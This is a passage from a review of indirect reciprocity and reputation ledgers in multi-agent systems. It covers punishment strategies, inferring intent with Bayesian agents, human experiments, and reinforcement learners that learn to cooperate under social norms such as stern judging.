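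APC responds to persistence in the opposite way, by punishing less when punishment doesn't work. The agent divides time into windows numbered from zero and counts those in which its partner's defections did not fall. If the partner never changes, the formula gives a punishment probability of 1/2 in window 3 and 1/10 in window 11. This keeps the agent from wasting payoff on a partner who will never learn. Tang and colleagues found that an ordinary learner facing APC moved towards cooperation. However, a patient thief could keep stealing until the agent had almost stopped punishing it.

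The case for stubbornness also assumes that punishers have identified the right agent. A thief can end the penalties by not stealing, but an agent punished by mistake may have nothing to change. If a stubborn punisher in the example penalises an innocent agent 100 times, the agent loses 200 units and the punisher loses 50. APC would gradually stop punishing the innocent agent, but it would also stop punishing the patient thief, because neither changes its behaviour in response to the penalties.

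## Can a ledger take account of intent?

A ledger can lead agents to penalise the innocent because its entries seldom show why an agent acted. Suppose an entry reads "Ana did not help Ben". An observer could judge the outcome (what Ben received), the act (what Ana chose, given her options) or the aim (what she was trying to achieve). At least four events could have produced that entry.

| What happened | Outcome for Ben | Ana's act | Ana's aim |
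|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: Ana tries to help but fails | No help | She chose to help | To help Ben |
| Inability: Ana has nothing to give | No help | She had no choice | To help Ben if she could |
| Mistaken belief: Ana wrongly thinks Ben is a defector | No help | She chose to refuse | To refuse a defector |
| Pretence: Ana wants to save c and claims Ben is a defector | No help | She chose to refuse | To save c |

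An observer who judges only by outcomes condemns Ana in all four cases. An observer who can also see her choice and her options excuses her in the cases of accident and inability. But Ana makes the same choice and gives the same explanation whether she is mistaken or pretending to be. Those two cases differ only in her beliefs, which nobody can see directly.

### Judging by results

Outcomes are the easiest of the three to observe. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that looks only at its own rewards. As in their earlier work on approximate Markov tit for tat, they trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy in advance. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold T, and defects otherwise. The threshold is

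T = (1 − α)ρ(CC) + αρ(CD),

where ρ(CC) is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ(CD) is its average when it cooperates with a defector, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is.

If two players each act as donor and recipient in every round of the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, these averages are 2 and −1. With α = 0.1, T is 1.7. A cooperating agent averages 3f − 1 per round with a partner who helps in a share f of rounds, so in the long run it keeps cooperating with anyone who helps in more than 90% of rounds, whatever their reasons for not helping in the rest.

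Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below T, the partner earns no more than under mutual defection. The proof assumes that average rewards settle at a level that doesn't depend on how the game began. The guarantees don't rule out a partner who cheats just rarely enough to keep the agent's average above T. When the average has fallen below T, the partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

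The method is most useful when agents can't see each other's actions. In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 point to the agent that catches it, but 3 to the other agent if it swims across and matures. Neither agent can see what the other catches, so approximate Markov tit for tat has no moves to evaluate. The consequentialist agent can observe only that fewer mature fish are arriving, but it kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

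### When bad luck looks like betrayal

Rewards are poor evidence of a partner's intent in a short game. Suppose that 5% of a partner's gifts fail by accident and that the threshold of 1.7 makes no allowance for this. One failure in the first ten rounds brings the agent's average down to 1.7 or lower, so the agent has a 40% chance of starting to defect against a well-meaning partner. If it waited until round 100 to check its average, at least ten gifts would have to fail for it to defect, which happens less than 3% of the time.

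Peysakhovich and Lerer reduce this problem by simulating many games between cooperators and basing the threshold on the unluckier ones. This helps only if the simulations include the accidents that happen in the real game.

Luck can also hide a betrayal. In the researchers' version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so together they do best if neither scores. In a riskier version, the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but after a defector has scored six times, there is still a 53% chance that the agent has lost nothing.

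| | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | Agent's extra loss to a defector, compared with always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong, consequentialist agent | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Standard Pong, approximate Markov tit for tat | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Risky Pong, consequentialist agent | −5.7 | 12.2 |
| Risky Pong, approximate Markov tit for tat | 2.5 | 3.1 |

In the risky version, when games lasted 1,000 time steps, partners of the consequentialist agent did better by defecting. Cooperation was still worthwhile for partners of approximate Markov tit for tat, because it estimates the expected effect of each move before the loss occurs.

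In the terms used here, approximate Markov tit for tat judges the act, although Peysakhovich and Lerer call it "intention-based". If Ana refuses Ben, the strategy calculates how much she gained by refusing, and that amount is the same whether she was mistaken about him or pretending to be.

### Inferring what kind of agent acted

To judge an agent's aim, an observer needs some idea of what different kinds of agent would have done. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator that judges others this way. In the simplest setting, it considers three types of agent. A selfish agent values only its own payoff, and an altruist values everyone's payoff equally. A Reciprocator values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Reciprocator.

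Let p be that belief. In the donation game, a Reciprocator helps if

−c + pb > 0,

or p > c/b, which is one third in the example. It starts with p = 0.5 for every stranger and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types, so it helps agents it knows nothing about. As it becomes more confident in a partner, it will pay more to help. At p = 0.9 it would pay up to 2.7 to give 3.

After each act it observes, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would act that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose agents do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, and Ben sees Ana refuse a stranger. A Reciprocator or an altruist would refuse a stranger only by accident, with probability 0.05, while a selfish agent would refuse with probability 0.95.

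| Type | Belief before | Chance of refusing | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 9% |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 5% |
| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 86% |

Ben's belief that Ana is a Reciprocator falls to 9%, so he refuses to help her. If Ana had instead refused Dia, whom everyone already considered selfish, Ben's belief would have risen to 66%, because a Reciprocator would refuse Dia too. The Reciprocator therefore treats this refusal as justified without any norm for justified refusals.

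If Ana had helped Dia instead, Ben would think it 86% likely that she was an altruist and 9% likely that she was a Reciprocator, so he would refuse to help her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only agents it recognises as its own type. In this example, the agent treats unconditional helpers as harshly as stern judging does.

Previous good conduct protects Ana from the effects of an accident. If Ben had seen her help one stranger before she refused another, the two acts would cancel out. His belief would return to its original 50%, and he would still be willing to help. After five acts of help, one refusal would hardly change his belief. A Reciprocator is therefore less forgiving of an early mistake than of a later one.

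Inability is also easy to handle if Ben knows Ana's options. When she has nothing to give, every type would do the same, so he learns nothing from her failure to help. A mistaken belief is harder to handle. The model predicts Ana's behaviour from the events that she and Ben both observed, so Ben can excuse her for helping a defector whose past conduct she never saw. But the model assumes that everyone who watched an event saw the same thing, so Ben doesn't allow for the possibility that Ana misread one of Dia's acts.

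If Ana is selfish, she can pass for a Reciprocator only for a while. While she refuses known defectors, she acts exactly as a Reciprocator would, so Ben will keep thinking it twice as likely that she is one. He can tell the difference only when she meets a partner who deserves help.

### How the Bayesian Reciprocator performed

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in evolutionary simulations where players tended to copy others who earned more. In one set, the costs, benefits and available choices changed at every meeting. The Reciprocator became the most common type when the same pairs interacted at least three times. When nobody met the same partner twice but everyone saw every act, it could sustain cooperation even if more than 20% of acts went wrong. It was much less tolerant of perception errors, which again made observers disagree, and selfish agents took over once observers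 misread 7.5% of acts.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's rivals included tit for tat, its generous version, unconditional defection and Pavlov, which the paper calls win-stay, lose-shift. The Reciprocator was the most common strategy in nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the standard strategies broke down completely once errors exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. Unconditional defection won when games were very short or errors very frequent.

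The Reciprocator had an advantage in the contest because its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the simulation, so it never met a strategy it hadn't considered. A learning agent in an open population could change its behaviour in ways that fit none of those types. The simulations also included no penalty for the extra computation.

### What people do when they can see intentions

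Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, showed some participants what their partners had intended, so they did not have to infer it. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In most groups, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, while the other groups played without errors. Some participants saw only their partner's actual move, and others also saw the intended one. Cooperation gave the partner either 1.5 or 4 times what it cost.

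The study covered 338 people. These were the shares of moves that were cooperative in the last four games of each session:

| | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

Showing participants their partner's intended moves restored cooperation to roughly the level of a game without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, participants' next move matched the intended one 82% of the time.

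A minority also took account of outcomes, and how they did so depended on the payoffs. At the lower benefit, about 15% of participants used a punitive strategy that counted accidental defections as deliberate. At the higher benefit, about 19% used a tolerant strategy that forgave a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident.

This is good evidence that people use information about intentions when it is reliable. But the computer always reported intentions truthfully, so participants had no reason to doubt its reports. Also, much of the comparison data came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

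People rely more on outcomes when they will not meet again. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave the roller all the money, one usually split it equally and one usually gave it all to the other player, but any die could produce any of these results. The other player could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9, at no cost.

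On average, the response was $4.29 lower after a selfish result than after an equal split, but only $1.47 lower when the roller had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. Of 30 responders, 11 reacted only to the result, 14 reacted to both the result and the choice of die, and none reacted only to the choice.

Part of this was a reaction to unequal payoffs. When rollers had only one die, which gave each result an equal chance, a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. The reaction was about twice as strong when rollers had some control. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents can teach people to be more careful, and that judging by results protects against people who lie about their intentions. Neither reason applied in their one-off game, but both could apply to a ledger that many agents use for a long time.

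### The case against recording intent

One objection to the Bayesian Reciprocator is the amount of computation it needs, because it has to keep track of what each group of observers has seen in common. A single set of shared beliefs is enough if everyone sees everything, but when different observers see different events, the worst case requires 2ᴺ sets for N agents, or more than a billion for 30 agents.

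Inference can also go wrong if the observer models other agents poorly. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, observers know the error rates and use Bayes' rule to judge what a donor intended. Cooperation was generally lower than when observers took acts at face value. The exception was image scoring, where excusing some refusals slowed the spread of bad labels.

Suppose again that execution and perception errors each occur 5% of the time. A well-meaning donor then appears to refuse a good recipient 9.5% of the time, and a defector appears to do so 95% of the time. If observers think that 90% of agents are good, they excuse 47% of such refusals. Observers who are 25% too optimistic, in the model's terms, excuse 55%.

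These observers start from the share of good agents in the whole population, so they give every donor the same benefit of the doubt, however often that donor has refused before. The Bayesian Reciprocator starts from its existing beliefs about the particular agent, so it soon stops excusing one that keeps refusing. This difference probably explains much of why inference helped in one model and harmed cooperation in the other.

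Offenders can also claim that a harm was accidental. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), participants in a noisy repeated game could tell their partners which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner either 4 or 3, depending on the version of the game. Messages increased cooperation when the benefit was 4 and reduced it when the benefit was 3. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages help only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. A ledger that accepted every claim of accident would therefore be least reliable where agents were most tempted to cheat.

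### Leniency and repeated evidence

Agents can allow for accidents without knowing what anyone intended. When Rand and colleagues hid intentions, many participants used lenient strategies, such as waiting for two defections in a row before retaliating. A well-meaning partner appears to defect in one round in eight, but twice in a row only one time in 64. Rand and colleagues estimated that, against the mix of strategies people used, this strategy would earn 29.6 points per game at the higher benefit, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. At the lower benefit, it would earn 1.5 points, compared with 3.7 for constant defection. A partner can also exploit this strategy by defecting every other round without provoking retaliation.

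A shared ledger can combine evidence from many partners who have each seen too little to judge an agent's intent. Suppose one in eight honest attempts to help fails, and the ledger excuses agents with up to five failures in twenty acts. It would excuse 97% of honest agents and less than 1% of those that deliberately refuse half the time and blame accidents, but it would also excuse 76% of those that deliberately refuse one time in ten.

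A longer record makes even this offender easier to catch. With a limit of 33 failures in 200 acts, it would escape detection only about 6% of the time, and the limit would wrongly flag about 4% of honest agents. By then, though, the offender would have deliberately refused about twenty partners. An honest agent that often had nothing to give would fail the same test unless the ledger also recorded what it was able to give.

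## Do reinforcement learners cooperate when a reputation rule is given to them?

In most of the models so far, a designer chose the agents' strategies in advance. Reinforcement learners start without a strategy and must learn from their own rewards that a good reputation is worth having. In tests where a fixed norm supplied public labels, the first learners mostly failed to learn this. Later ones did better, depending on the norm and on how they learned.

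### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a program pairs agents at random for a single meeting. Each agent sees its own label and its partner's, then helps or refuses. Both agents usually act at once, which makes each meeting a prisoner's dilemma. A central observer then applies the norm and gives both agents new labels, so a label lasts only until its owner next acts.

A simple learner keeps its estimates in a table. With two possible labels for each agent and two actions, the table has eight entries. After each meeting, Q-learning adjusts the entry that the agent just used:

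Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the next situation. The learning rate β sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later counts. The maximum selects the best action available in the next situation.

An agent must first learn that it earns more per meeting when its own label is good. Its estimate of the value of helping a good partner begins to include that gain only afterward.

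An agent that could see only its partner's label would never reach the second stage, because the next situation would look the same to it whether it had helped or refused. Its estimates for the two actions would differ only by c, in favor of refusing. The designers' choice of what an agent can observe can therefore determine the result before learning begins.

### Why learners can miss a stable outcome

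Learners easily learn to refuse bad partners, as the discriminator does, because refusing saves c at once and, under stern judging or simple standing, also earns a good label. They have more difficulty learning to help good partners, because refusing them also saves c at once, while the penalty comes later and only from partners who act on labels.

Suppose a share x of the population discriminates and the rest ignore labels. Helping a good partner is then worthwhile if γxb > c, so discriminators must make up more than c/(γb) of the population. With c = 1, the shares needed are these:

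| Discount factor γ | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | No share is enough | 67% | 33% |

At the start, x is close to zero, so every learner's experience favours refusing. If enough agents start discriminating by chance before the others settle on refusal, helping becomes the better choice and the rest follow. Otherwise the population settles on defection.

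### The early negative result

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners labels under stern judging, with one label in a thousand assigned wrongly. The agents chose at random 10% of the time and had a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers used 20 random seeds, and each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters.

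When b was five times c, the agents cooperated barely more than under a useless norm that labels everyone bad. Even when b was ten times c, cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models of a population of the same size, in which agents copy successful neighbours, predict 70–75% cooperation when b is five times c.

The agents' discount factor of 0.99 is far above the 0.2 that a population of discriminators would need, so impatience can't explain the gap. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the gap to two problems. Each agent learns as if the others will keep behaving as they do now, which makes defection look best, and the others' early behaviour is too erratic for the agent to learn a label's value. An imitator avoids both problems because it can copy a successful discriminator without knowing why the strategy works.

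The paper is unclear about what the learners could see. It describes a learner's situation as its partner's reputation, but it lists 16 possible rules that also depend on the learner's own label. If the learners saw only their partners' labels, that alone would explain the failure, but not why the same kind of learner succeeded in the next experiment.

### Fixed discriminators and introspection

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. With b/c = 5, cooperation rose abruptly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes.

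The threshold is close to what the calculation above predicts. In a group of ten, each learner has nine possible partners. If one of them is a fixed discriminator, a good label is worth 0.99 × 5/9 = 0.55, less than the 1 unit saved by refusing. With two fixed discriminators, the label is worth 1.10, so helping is the better choice even if every other learner ignores labels.

The learners ended up with the same strategy as the fixed agents rather than helping unconditionally, because stern judging gives a bad label to anyone who helps a bad partner. The fixed agents also determined what the labels meant. Without them, a population could settle on helping only agents labelled bad. Under stern judging, each act of help would then earn another bad label, so everyone would keep helping everyone. This reversed convention works as well as the usual one, but a population divided between the two does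 badly.

The second remedy changed each agent's reward to a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. Cooperation reached at most 75%, with weights of 0.6 to 0.8 on the imagined meeting, and agents sometimes split between the two conventions. Combining a weight of 0.6 with only 5% fixed discriminators brought cooperation to at least 90%.

Introspection is a less convincing test of the ledger than fixed discriminators. If the copy makes the same move as the agent, helping earns b − c = 4 in the imagined meeting and refusing earns nothing. Any weight above 0.2 on this imagined payoff then makes helping worthwhile, even if nobody reads labels. Fixed agents don't change the learners' rewards, so the learners help only because of how others respond to their labels. Anastassacos and colleagues also had agents learn the norm, a harder problem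 discussed in the next section.

### Two groups and unequal treatment

A population can cooperate a great deal while some of its members receive little help. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, divided a population into two groups and let norms and strategies depend on whether donor and recipient belonged to the same group. Each norm has one rule for encounters within a group and another for encounters between groups. Each rule assigns one of two labels in each of four cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 norms.

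The agents played the donation game with one donor per meeting, so the reward for helping came later. Smit and Santos handled the delay by having each recipient attribute the help it did or didn't receive to its own latest act as a donor. An agent that helped and then received help therefore raised its estimate of the value of helping.

In their stability analysis, a defecting majority leads the minority to defect as well, but a defecting minority does not lead the majority to defect. The threshold for discriminators may explain this. Suppose the minority is 20% of the population, b = 3 and c = 1. If the majority refuses everyone, a minority member with a good label can expect help from at most one donor in five, worth 0.6, which is less than the 1 it loses by helping. If the minority defects instead, a majority member can expect help from four donors in five, worth 2.4, which is more than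 the 1 it loses.

The norm also affects who receives help. Under a norm that never gives a bad label for refusing an outsider, agents have no reason to help the other group, so a majority member can still expect 2.4 from a good label but a minority member only 0.6. The majority would keep cooperating, while minority members would gain too little to help even each other. Smit and Santos found that norms favouring encounters within a group can still lead to fairly equal treatment, but only if the agents' strategies favour encounters between groups.

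When Q-learners replaced the fixed strategies, average cooperation fell and fewer norms led to fair cooperation. When help was worth little, the population reached a fair or cooperative outcome only if some agents were cooperative from the start. So a norm that passes a stability test for fairness may not lead learners to treat both groups fairly.

### Which norm and which algorithm

More recent results are more encouraging. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) placed 500 Q-learners in the standard experiment, where each could see both labels. They learned to discriminate and cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring, shunning and a norm that labels everyone bad.

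Under both successful norms, discriminators and defectors competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the whole population moved quickly to cooperation. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators for this than simple standing did. This is probably because stern judging penalises helping bad partners, which gives learners a stronger incentive to treat good and bad partners differently.

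Chiva Gil also compared versions of the learning algorithm under stern judging, with b/c between 2 and 8. Some versions adjusted their estimates after every meeting, while others collected a batch of meetings first. A batch learner can average the results and adjust each estimate once, or work through the meetings one at a time. With a learning rate of 0.1, if an action appears ten times in a batch, its estimate moves 10% of the way to the new value with averaging, but about 65% of the way when the meetings are processed one at a time. If the action appears once, its estimate moves 10% of the way with either method.

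Populations were more likely to reach the tipping point when updates were more random, or when the estimates for frequently used actions changed faster. So the algorithm matters as well as the norm, and a failure with one algorithm isn't good evidence that the ledger is at fault. These results are preliminary and come from a three-page paper, which also reports that what agents observe matters, but not which choices of observation failed.

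### How much the future has to count

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* how much weight learners must give to later rewards. They proved that a set of strategies is stable under Q-learning if, in every situation, the prescribed action has a strictly higher expected discounted return than any alternative. The same condition applies to actor–critic learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

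In their model of indirect reciprocity, an agent reads its partner's label with probability q and treats the partner as good if it can't. Under image scoring, discriminators are stable when

γq > c/b.

This is Nowak's condition with the discount factor added, because the loss of b comes one meeting later. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, γ must be above two thirds. For the leading eight norms, when labels are always readable, the condition is γ > c/b.

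Geng and colleagues simulated 100 learners with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, and set the learners' initial estimates to favour refusing everyone. Under image scoring, which failed in Chiva Gil's experiment, the learners moved from defection to discrimination on average over 100 runs.

The two results are consistent because Geng and colleagues' agents had to refuse bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. That restriction removes the usual objection to image scoring, that a donor gains by helping bad partners too. In separate simulations, learners that started by defecting could reach each of the leading eight strategies under that strategy's own norm.

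The 2021 study of ten learners showed that patience alone is not enough for cooperation. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection to chance variation in learners' experience. An agent that updates from a small batch of meetings sometimes gets an unusual run of good results from helping and changes its behaviour. This noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of meetings in the batch, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

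In a direct test of batch size in a stag hunt without reputations, agents with smaller batches moved from defection to cooperation faster. The calculated rate of such moves falls exponentially as batches grow. But noise can also push agents out of cooperation. In the limit of rare exploration, noise favours cooperation if cooperating is the better choice against a partner who picks at random. This condition holds in the tested game, where cooperating against such a partner earns 2 on average and defecting earns 1.5.

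The 2021 and 2026 studies also differed in population size, learning rate and how exploration changed over time, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

Geng and colleagues also found that learners can appear to cooperate without a ledger. In a one-shot donation game, two Q-learners that begin with optimistic payoff estimates can keep helping each other if they explore less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, or 42% with b = 3 and c = 1. Whenever both switch to refusing, their estimate for refusing drops quickly, while their estimate for helping stays high because they now seldom update it. They soon go back to helping, although each would earn more by refusing.

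An experiment with a ledger therefore needs a comparison in which labels carry no useful information. Chiva Gil's experiment includes one, a norm that labelled everyone bad, and the same kind of learner defected under it. Geng and colleagues guarded against the problem by starting their reputation learners with estimates that favoured refusal.

### Adding punishment and a choice of partners

In these experiments, agents can punish others only by withholding help, and they must accept whichever partner they meet. *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) added costly punishment and a choice of partners. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. They learned with neural networks instead of tables, with separate networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing.

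Every agent had a public score that lasted for its whole life. Cooperation added one point and defection subtracted one. Punishing a defector added two points, while punishing a cooperator subtracted three. In direct punishment, an agent could punish the partner it had just played. In third-party punishment, an agent outside the game could punish one of the players. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested each kind alone and both together. They tested each of these three setups with random partners and with partners whom agents chose by score, and ran each of the six conditions 20 times.

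Punishing took 10 units of reward from the punisher and 3 from the target. Under one reward scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 units back, for a net loss of 3. The agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed in all six conditions. The two reputation points earned by punishing a defector were evidently too weak an incentive, and an agent could earn the same number by cooperating twice. Under the other scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 12 units back, for a net gain of 2, and all six populations learned to cooperate.

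With profitable punishment, the conditions compared as follows at the end of training:

| Punishment available | Cooperation | Total reward | Effect of choosing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Slightly lower than the others | Highest | More cooperation and steadier behaviour |
| Third-party | High | In between | Slightly slower learning |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Slightly slower learning |

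The most cooperative population was the poorest because its agents had twice as many chances to punish and never stopped punishing cooperators. Each wrongful punishment removes 13 units from the group, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. A justified one removes only 1 because the simulation creates 12 units to reward the punisher. If that reward came from other agents, each justified punishment would also remove 13.

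For about the first 140 episodes, agents with direct punishment often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became rare, so did punishment, and some agents went back to free riding. This produced small cycles of defection and punishment when agents had random partners, but not when they could choose partners.

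In all three conditions with partner choice, agents learned to select cooperators almost every time. A good score therefore brought an agent more games, which is a different reward from receiving help in the next game. Agents with direct punishment didn't see scores when playing or punishing, because scores had not helped them in preliminary tests. With random partners, scores therefore affected none of these agents' decisions. Agents with third-party punishment did use scores when playing. In a further test without punishment, access to scores and past interactions did not produce cooperation.

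Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) acknowledge in the preprint of the study that all agents had complete and accurate scores and that the simulation decided which punishments were justified. The agents had to learn whether to enforce the rule, but never had to tell punishment from predation themselves.

### Reputation inside the learning process

In the standard experiment, an agent's reputation affects it only through how others respond. In several models from 2026, reputation also changes how the agent learns. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) describes Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and explore more when their reputation is low relative to those around them. For example, if an agent with a bad reputation picks an action at random in 20% of rounds, it cooperates by chance in 10% of rounds and can repair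 its reputation. If an agent with a good reputation picks at random in only 2% of rounds, it defects by chance in 1% and seldom damages its reputation.

*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) studies a related mechanism, in which reputation affects how agents learn from one another. These agents don't all have to work out the value of cooperation alone, which the 2021 learners struggled to do.

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) makes reputation part of the reward and keeps the game and the network of neighbours fixed. If the weight on reputation is large enough, an agent gains by protecting its good reputation even when nobody acts on it. The reputation bonus in Wu's gossip experiments has a similar effect. In the model, including reputation promotes cooperation only under some conditions, and the benefit disappears in two regimes.

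## Can learning agents build a reputation system for themselves?

When a fixed norm supplies the labels, agents only have to learn to act on them. Without one, they must also learn to assign ratings that mean something, and neither skill pays without the other. Suppose Ana helps Ben. Other agents will treat her better later only if Ben's ratings distinguish helpers from refusers and if later donors act on those ratings. Let d be a helper's chance of a good rating minus a refuser's, and let x be the share of donors who act on ratings. Helping is worthwhile if

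xdb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the product xd must exceed one third. A population halfway to both skills, with x = d = 0.5, reaches only 0.25, so its members still do better by refusing. At the start x and d are both close to zero, and a small improvement in one has almost no effect, because ratings help only if they are better than random and agents read them.

Ben also has little reason to rate Ana accurately. By the time he rates her, he has already received her help, so an accurate rating mostly benefits strangers who meet her later.

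Anastassacos and colleagues' Q-learners struggled even with a fixed norm, and they faced this double problem when they also had to learn the norm. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, cooperation did not emerge from scratch, and the remedies were again fixed-strategy agents and introspective rewards.

### Reputations held in memory

An earlier experiment avoided half the problem by doing without ratings. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) let every agent watch every game and remember it, so agents had to learn only how to respond to what they had seen. The method changes the rewards during training. In each episode:

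1. The program splits the agents into random groups, some with only one member.
2. Each agent's reward becomes a weighted average of the payoffs in its group, with random weights.
3. Each agent sees a noisy version of the weights. The amount of noise differs between agents, and each agent knows how noisy its own information is.

In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent that puts more than a third of its weight on its partner's payoff gains by cooperating, whatever the partner does. If Ana can't tell whether Ben cares about her payoff, she has to judge by how he acts. Baker hypothesized that agents trained under this uncertainty would learn to respond to each other's conduct, and would keep doing so when tested with purely selfish payoffs.

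Baker tested for reputation in groups of three agents. Two agents, chosen at random, played at each step, for 20 steps on average. In one test, a trained agent only watched until the last step, when it played an agent that had always cooperated or always defected against others. Agents trained with random preferences and uncertainty defected much more often against the defector. Agents trained on selfish payoffs, or with random preferences but no uncertainty, did not distinguish between cooperators and defectors.

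In a harder test, Ana played a few rounds with Ben, another trained agent. Ben then played against an agent that always defected, and finally Ana played with each of them. Ideally she would cooperate with Ben and defect against the defector. In some runs she cooperated with Ben up to 60% more than with the defector, which Baker describes as by no means perfect. The test comes close to measuring whether the agents excuse justified retaliation, since Ana may have seen Ben defect against the defector. But she had also played with Ben herself, and Baker doesn't report whether her response depended on how he had treated the defector.

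For reputation to emerge, agents needed some uncertainty about the weights. They also needed to play often against earlier versions of themselves, probably because this exposed them to more varied behaviour. Baker tested the effect of unequal information only in the two-player game. When both players saw the same noisy weights, they ended up always defecting. When they saw different readings with the same amount of noise, they cooperated, but often with constant defectors too. Baker later found that adding antisocial preferences made reputation emerge much more reliably, but gave no figures.

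Since the training rewards often favoured helping others, these agents did not discover cooperation from selfish payoffs alone. Baker also left larger populations to future work. Agents in a large population need to rely on others' opinions, which three agents who see everything can do without.

### Reputation in a shared clean-up task

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2023) compared learning agents with people in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Both played Clean Up, a game like CleanUp-Lite in which apples depend on a clean river. Human groups cooperated effectively when players could identify each other and track reputations, but failed to organise when everyone was anonymous. The learning agents showed the same difference. The model also correctly predicted that people would share the work by taking turns instead of each keeping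 to a fixed territory.

McKee and colleagues gave their agents an intrinsic motivation for reputation on top of the reward for apples. The model therefore helps explain how agents that already care about their reputation coordinate their work, but it doesn't show whether agents rewarded only for apples would come to care about theirs.

### Putting ratings into the reward

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn to rate each other, but they too built the value of a good reputation into the reward. Their 400 agents sat on a grid, and each played with its four neighbours. One network chose whether to cooperate, using the agent's own reputation and its neighbours'. Another used the neighbours' moves and reputations to give each of them a rating between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running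 average of the ratings it receives, and its reward is

βr + (1 − β)Pr,

where r is its payoff from the games and β is a weight between 0 and 1. If β = 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with a reputation of zero keeps half.

Ren and colleagues give exact figures for two prisoner's dilemmas. In the harder one, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each player 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3. If ratings are already accurate, cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors have a reputation of 0.

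| Neighbours who cooperate | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Reward for defecting if reputation didn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

An agent with two or more cooperative neighbours earns more by cooperating, even if nobody treats it differently because of its reputation. This fits the simulations, where cooperation fell at first, survived in clusters and then spread from them.

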